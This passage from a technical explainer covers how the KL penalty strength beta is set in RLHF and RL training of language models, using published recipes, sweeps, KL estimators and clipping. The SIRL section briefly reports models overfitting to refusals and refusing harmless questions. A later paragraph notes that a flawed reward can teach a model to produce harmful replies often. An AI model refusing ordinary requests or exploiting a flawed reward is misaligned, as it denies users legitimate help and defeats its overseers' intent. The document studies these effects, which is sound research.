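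According to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, most developers have since returned to a small fixed β or no penalty. TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its adaptive KL controller. PyTorch still has one, *AdaptiveKLController*, with settings for the starting β, the target KL and how strongly the controller reacts.

### Fixed values in published recipes

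Fixed values of β differ by a factor of 100 between recipes. The table includes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and two open chat models from 2023, Zephyr and Tulu 2, whose settings Liu and colleagues report. DEPO, from *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), collects new preference labels between rounds of training. SIRL, from *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for confident replies, which on harmful requests are mostly refusals. The number-puzzle recipe is from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

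| Recipe | β | Reward | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 0.1 | Learned, scaled to variance 1 | GPT-2 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.03 | Learned, scaled to variance 1 | GPT-2 |
| InstructGPT | 0.01–0.02 | Learned from human comparisons | SFT model |
| Zephyr, Tulu 2 | 0.1 | Implicit in DPO, from labelled pairs | SFT model |
| DEPO | 0.03 | Implicit in a DPO-style loss | SFT model |
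| SIRL | 0.001 | Confidence, rescaled within each group of replies | Instruction-tuned model |
| Number puzzles | 0.005 | Automatic check | Instruction-tuned model |

These numbers are not comparable, because one unit of reward means something different in almost every row. In the two summarisation recipes, one unit is one standard deviation of the scores of the prior's replies. In DPO, a reply that scores one unit higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. For the puzzles, one unit is the difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one.

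At β = 0.005, passing the check multiplies a reply's odds by e²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶. Changing β stops having a noticeable effect on the target's success rate at far smaller multipliers.

SIRL's β describes the outcome even less well. Its reward is the negative of the average entropy per token, and in the four models tested, safe replies had 0.37 to 0.68 nats less entropy than harmful ones. But the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of replies, as GRPO does. If half the replies in a group are confident and half are not, the gap between them becomes 2, regardless of its original size. At β = 0.001, a gap of 2 shifts the target log-odds by 2,000 nats, which no real model will reach. The reward also changes during training as the model changes, so the target formula applies only loosely, and the final behaviour depends heavily on when training stops.

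### Trying several values

In a sweep, practitioners train the same model at several values of β and compare the results. For InstructGPT, human ratings were poor at both β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues swept β for DPO on the same two SFT models they used to compare priors, with each model as its own prior. The table gives the resulting AlpacaEval 2 scores.

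| β | Mistral 7B SFT | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text |

Both models did best well below the usual β = 0.1, but halving Tulu 2's best value made that model worse than it was before DPO, and halving the value again made the model unusable. The small differences in score may be noise, since Mistral's score fell when β dropped from 0.1 to 0.05, then rose again at lower values.

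As β fell, Tulu 2 got better at ranking existing replies but worse at writing its own. It gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one in 46% of validation pairs at β = 0.1, 61% at 0.01 and 68% at 0.005. A developer who chose β by ranking accuracy would therefore have picked 0.005, the value at which the model failed. Liu and colleagues found that lower values of β changed the probabilities of more tokens by large amounts, and suggest that this made the models unstable.

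The SIRL sweep shows a similar conflict between measures. Shen and colleagues measured the share of jailbreak attacks the model resisted and its scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HumanEval, a programming test. The first row gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before training.

| β | Attacks resisted | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3% | 70.9 | 59.1 |
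| 0.01 | 93.6% | – | – |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 71.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 5.6 points lower | 3.7 points lower |

Lowering β from 0.001 to 0.0001 blocked another 0.6% of attacks but reduced general ability by several points. Shen and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting to refusals. When they trained a related Qwen model for a long time, it occasionally refused harmless questions. The reward measures confidence, so a confident refusal of a harmless question scores as high as a confident refusal of a harmful one.

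Results were much less sensitive to β in the DEPO sweep, where Llama 3 8B models were trained for three rounds at each value. The win rate is measured against replies to AlpacaEval prompts.

| β | Win rate after round 1 | Win rate after round 3 | GSM8K after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80.5% | 92.3% | 77.3% |
| 0.03 | 80.2% | 92.8% | 78.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.9% | 92.1% | 77.8% |

The middle value of β gave the highest win rate, but by less than a point, while two more rounds of training added about 12 points at every β. The sweep does not isolate the effect of β, because the researchers also changed the weight of an exploration bonus to keep its product with β constant. The lower values may have done little harm because each round added new labels, which let training correct replies that the earlier labels did not cover.

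Using an automatic check, Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β worked better across the range they tried, from 1 down to 0.05. The target formula predicts this at the upper end of the range. If the prior solves a problem half the time, the target solves it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.3. Below about 0.2 the target is almost perfect, so any further gain must come from faster or better training.

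### Changing the temperature after training

A sweep needs a separate training run for every β. A method called decoding-time realignment, which Tianlin Liu and co-authors introduced in 2024, approximates the other values from a single trained model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates their result. Suppose p_β is the target at the β used in training, and the developer wants the target at another temperature β′. The log-ratio between p_β and the prior is the reward divided by β, up to a constant. Multiplying that log-ratio by a = β/β′ therefore gives

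p_β′(y) ∝ p0(y)^(1 − a) × p_β(y)^a

For example, suppose training at β = 0.1 moved the odds between two replies from 1:1 to 9:1. At β′ = 0.2, a = 1/2 and the odds become 3:1, while at β′ = 0.05, a = 2 and they become 81:1. No reward model is needed, because the trained model already contains the reward's effect.

The formula is exact for whole texts, but a language model generates one token at a time, so in practice the method combines the two models' next-token scores with weights 1 − a and a, then normalises at each step. This is an approximation because the correct probability for a token also depends on how well its possible continuations would score at the new temperature. Generation also takes more compute because both models must run.

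The approximation is riskier when a is above 1 because the weight on the prior is then negative. Small errors in very low prior probabilities can become large errors in the result, as they can in the method that transfers a small model's fine-tuning to a large one. The formula also assumes that training reached its target. If training stopped halfway, a = 2 doubles the change it made, but the result is not the target at half the β set for training. A developer can still use the approximation to find a promising strength and then train a model at that strength.

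*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same formula during training. It estimates how the log-probability ratio for each pair would change at slightly higher and lower temperatures, then sets a separate β for that pair. DPO already computes the prior's scores, so the estimate needs no additional model runs.

None of these methods can determine which strength is best. To find it, a developer needs some scores that are more trustworthy than the reward. HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues proposed alongside best-of-Poisson sampling, uses a small set of such scores to find the selection strength at which true quality peaks.

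The principle is easiest to see for the tilt. As the inverse temperature λ = 1/β increases, the average true quality V changes at the rate

dE[V]/dλ = Cov(V, r)

where both the average and the covariance are under the current target. Quality rises as long as better replies also tend to have higher rewards. It peaks where the covariance reaches zero, and falls once the highest-reward replies are worse than the rest.

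Suppose a prior's replies fall into four groups, and the reward model has a blind spot at the top.

| Share of the prior's replies | Reward | Trusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 |

The average trusted score is 0.70 under the prior. As β decreases, the average rises to a peak of about 0.85 near β = 1.5, then falls to 0.45 at β = 0.5. Changing β only reweights the replies, so the same trusted scores can be used for every candidate β. SLOP's calibration also uses a small set of true answers, but it fits the weight on the prior as well.

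This approach works only if the trusted set includes replies from the blind spot. If one in 10,000 of the prior's replies were flawed, instead of one in ten, a few hundred samples would probably contain no flawed replies. The trusted score would then appear to keep rising as β fell.

### Recipes with no penalty

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still include a KL penalty. Many developers have dropped it for models that reason or use tools. Lambert lists GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty so the model would improve faster, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3, which have neither a penalty nor a fixed reference model.

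Lambert also reports a direct test from a project he worked on, *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to carry out tasks through a computer's command line. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe used no penalty (β = 0). That recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%.

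The main danger in such runs, unlike in RLHF, is that the training data no longer match the model being updated. An agent may take more than 20 turns on one task, so developers often save time by generating its attempts with a slightly older copy of the model. The software that generates text can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Lambert reports that in TMax, instability grew beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5.

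Developers therefore limit the distance from the model that generated the text, not from the original prior. TMax uses the DPPO algorithm, which ignores a token in training if its probability under the current model is too far from its probability under the model that generated it. DPPO measures the difference between the two probabilities, while PPO uses their ratio. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10 but the difference is only 0.0009. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 has a ratio of only 1.6 but a difference of 0.3, and it changes what the model writes much more.

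This limit keeps each update small, but it doesn't keep the model close to a fixed reference over a long run. *GLM-5* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. To preserve earlier skills, the developers also train the model throughout to match its versions from earlier stages, using text that the current model generates.

Without the KL term, the tilted distribution is no longer the target of these runs. Every model that always passes the check earns the same reward, so the starting model, the algorithm, the order of the data and the stopping point determine which of these models a run approaches. A designer can't write down and inspect the result in advance, and can only test the trained model.

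### Why training without a penalty can stay close to its start

Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. Among the many models that perform a new task well, reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the original in KL. The forward KL, measured only on the new task's prompts, predicted how much of its earlier skills the model had forgotten, with an R² of 0.96.

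They traced the difference to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning trains on replies the model itself wrote, so it mostly makes some of the model's existing behaviour more common. Supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards text it would almost never have written. Also penalising bad replies during training made no discernible difference.

The filtered prior may explain this. If a model keeps only its own correct replies and learns to reproduce them in the same proportions, it moves to the always-correct distribution closest to its original one. Each round of training on the model's own samples roughly approximates that step.

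The effect can be large. In an experiment that Lambert also recounts, Chu and co-authors trained models to navigate using compass directions, then tested them with "left" and "right" instead. Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning without a penalty can still lose abilities, even though it stays closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning does. In the Lean experiment, a model trained with GRPO and no penalty could no longer prove some theorems that its prior could prove. Staying close also does not protect against a flawed reward, because a model that already writes a harmful reply occasionally can learn to write it often without moving far from the starting model. Lambert argues that the penalty matters less with automatic checks because they are much harder to exploit than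 learned rewards. That is a reason to drop the penalty for mathematics or code, but not for a chat model that learns from a preference model.

### When the KL estimate changes the objective

Even when a recipe includes β, the training code may not apply the penalty that the formula describes. Nobody can sum the KL over every possible text, so developers estimate it from samples. Two estimators are common. For a token with probability π under the current model and p0 under the prior,

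K1 = log(π/p0)

K3 = p0/π − 1 − log(p0/π)

Suppose the model gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5, and the prior gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both estimators average 0.14 nats, which is the true KL. Many developers prefer K3 because it varies less between samples and is never negative.

But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimate that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient. The gradient depends on whether the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it directly to the training loss. Shah and colleagues compared the four combinations on models trained on their own current samples.

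| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero gradient on average, often unstable |
| K3 | Biased gradient, training collapsed | Biased gradient, stable training |

Adding K1 to the loss has no effect on average. Its expected gradient is the average gradient of log π(y) over the model's own samples, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. A developer could set β to 1 this way and get the objective for β = 0, with extra noise. In the experiments, some runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed like runs with no penalty.

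GRPO usually includes the K3 estimator of the KL divergence in the loss. Its gradient at each token is that of a forward KL, so it penalises the model for giving too little probability to tokens that the prior favours. Training with K3 is stable, but it does not move the model towards the exponential tilt, and the β in the training settings is not the temperature in the target formula.

Subtracting K1 from the reward also led to higher accuracy than using K3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics at β = 0.05, the relative gains were 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

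Another bias appears when an older copy of the model generates the training text. If a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.3 since that copy was made, its penalty should count three times as much, because the current model would write it three times as often. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, note that GRPO omits this weight from its KL term. Their corrected method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a popular alternative, on competition mathematics. The method also changed the clipping and updated the prior during training, so the correction may account for only part of the gain.

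Even an imperfect penalty can help stabilize training. When Shah and colleagues trained on text from much older copies of the model, runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stayed stable at β = 0.005. This agrees with the TMax finding that a small penalty makes collapses less severe.

### Clipping and early stopping

PPO and GRPO also limit how much each batch can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, if a token in a well-rewarded reply starts at a probability of 0.01, the reward stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 0.012. In GRPO, the KL penalty is outside this limit, so it keeps pulling the probability back toward the prior. The balance between reward and prior in a given update can therefore differ from the balance β sets. If the penalty is part of the reward, as in the usual form of PPO, the limit applies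 to both.

Early stopping can matter more than either effect. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a small version of their sentiment task, where they could estimate the best possible reward at each KL by reweighting many samples from the prior. After two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, the model's reward was still well below that optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap.

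With a pass-or-fail reward, a developer can work out which temperature a run reached. Suppose the prior passes 10% of the time and β is 0.1. The target passes 99.96% of the time, but training stops when the model passes 60%. The tilt with a 60% success rate has β = 0.38 and is 0.75 nats from the prior. If the model's measured KL is also about 0.75 nats, the model is close to that weaker tilt. If the KL is 3 nats, the model has also changed in ways that did not raise its success rate, such as dropping some of the correct answers, so no value of β describes it.
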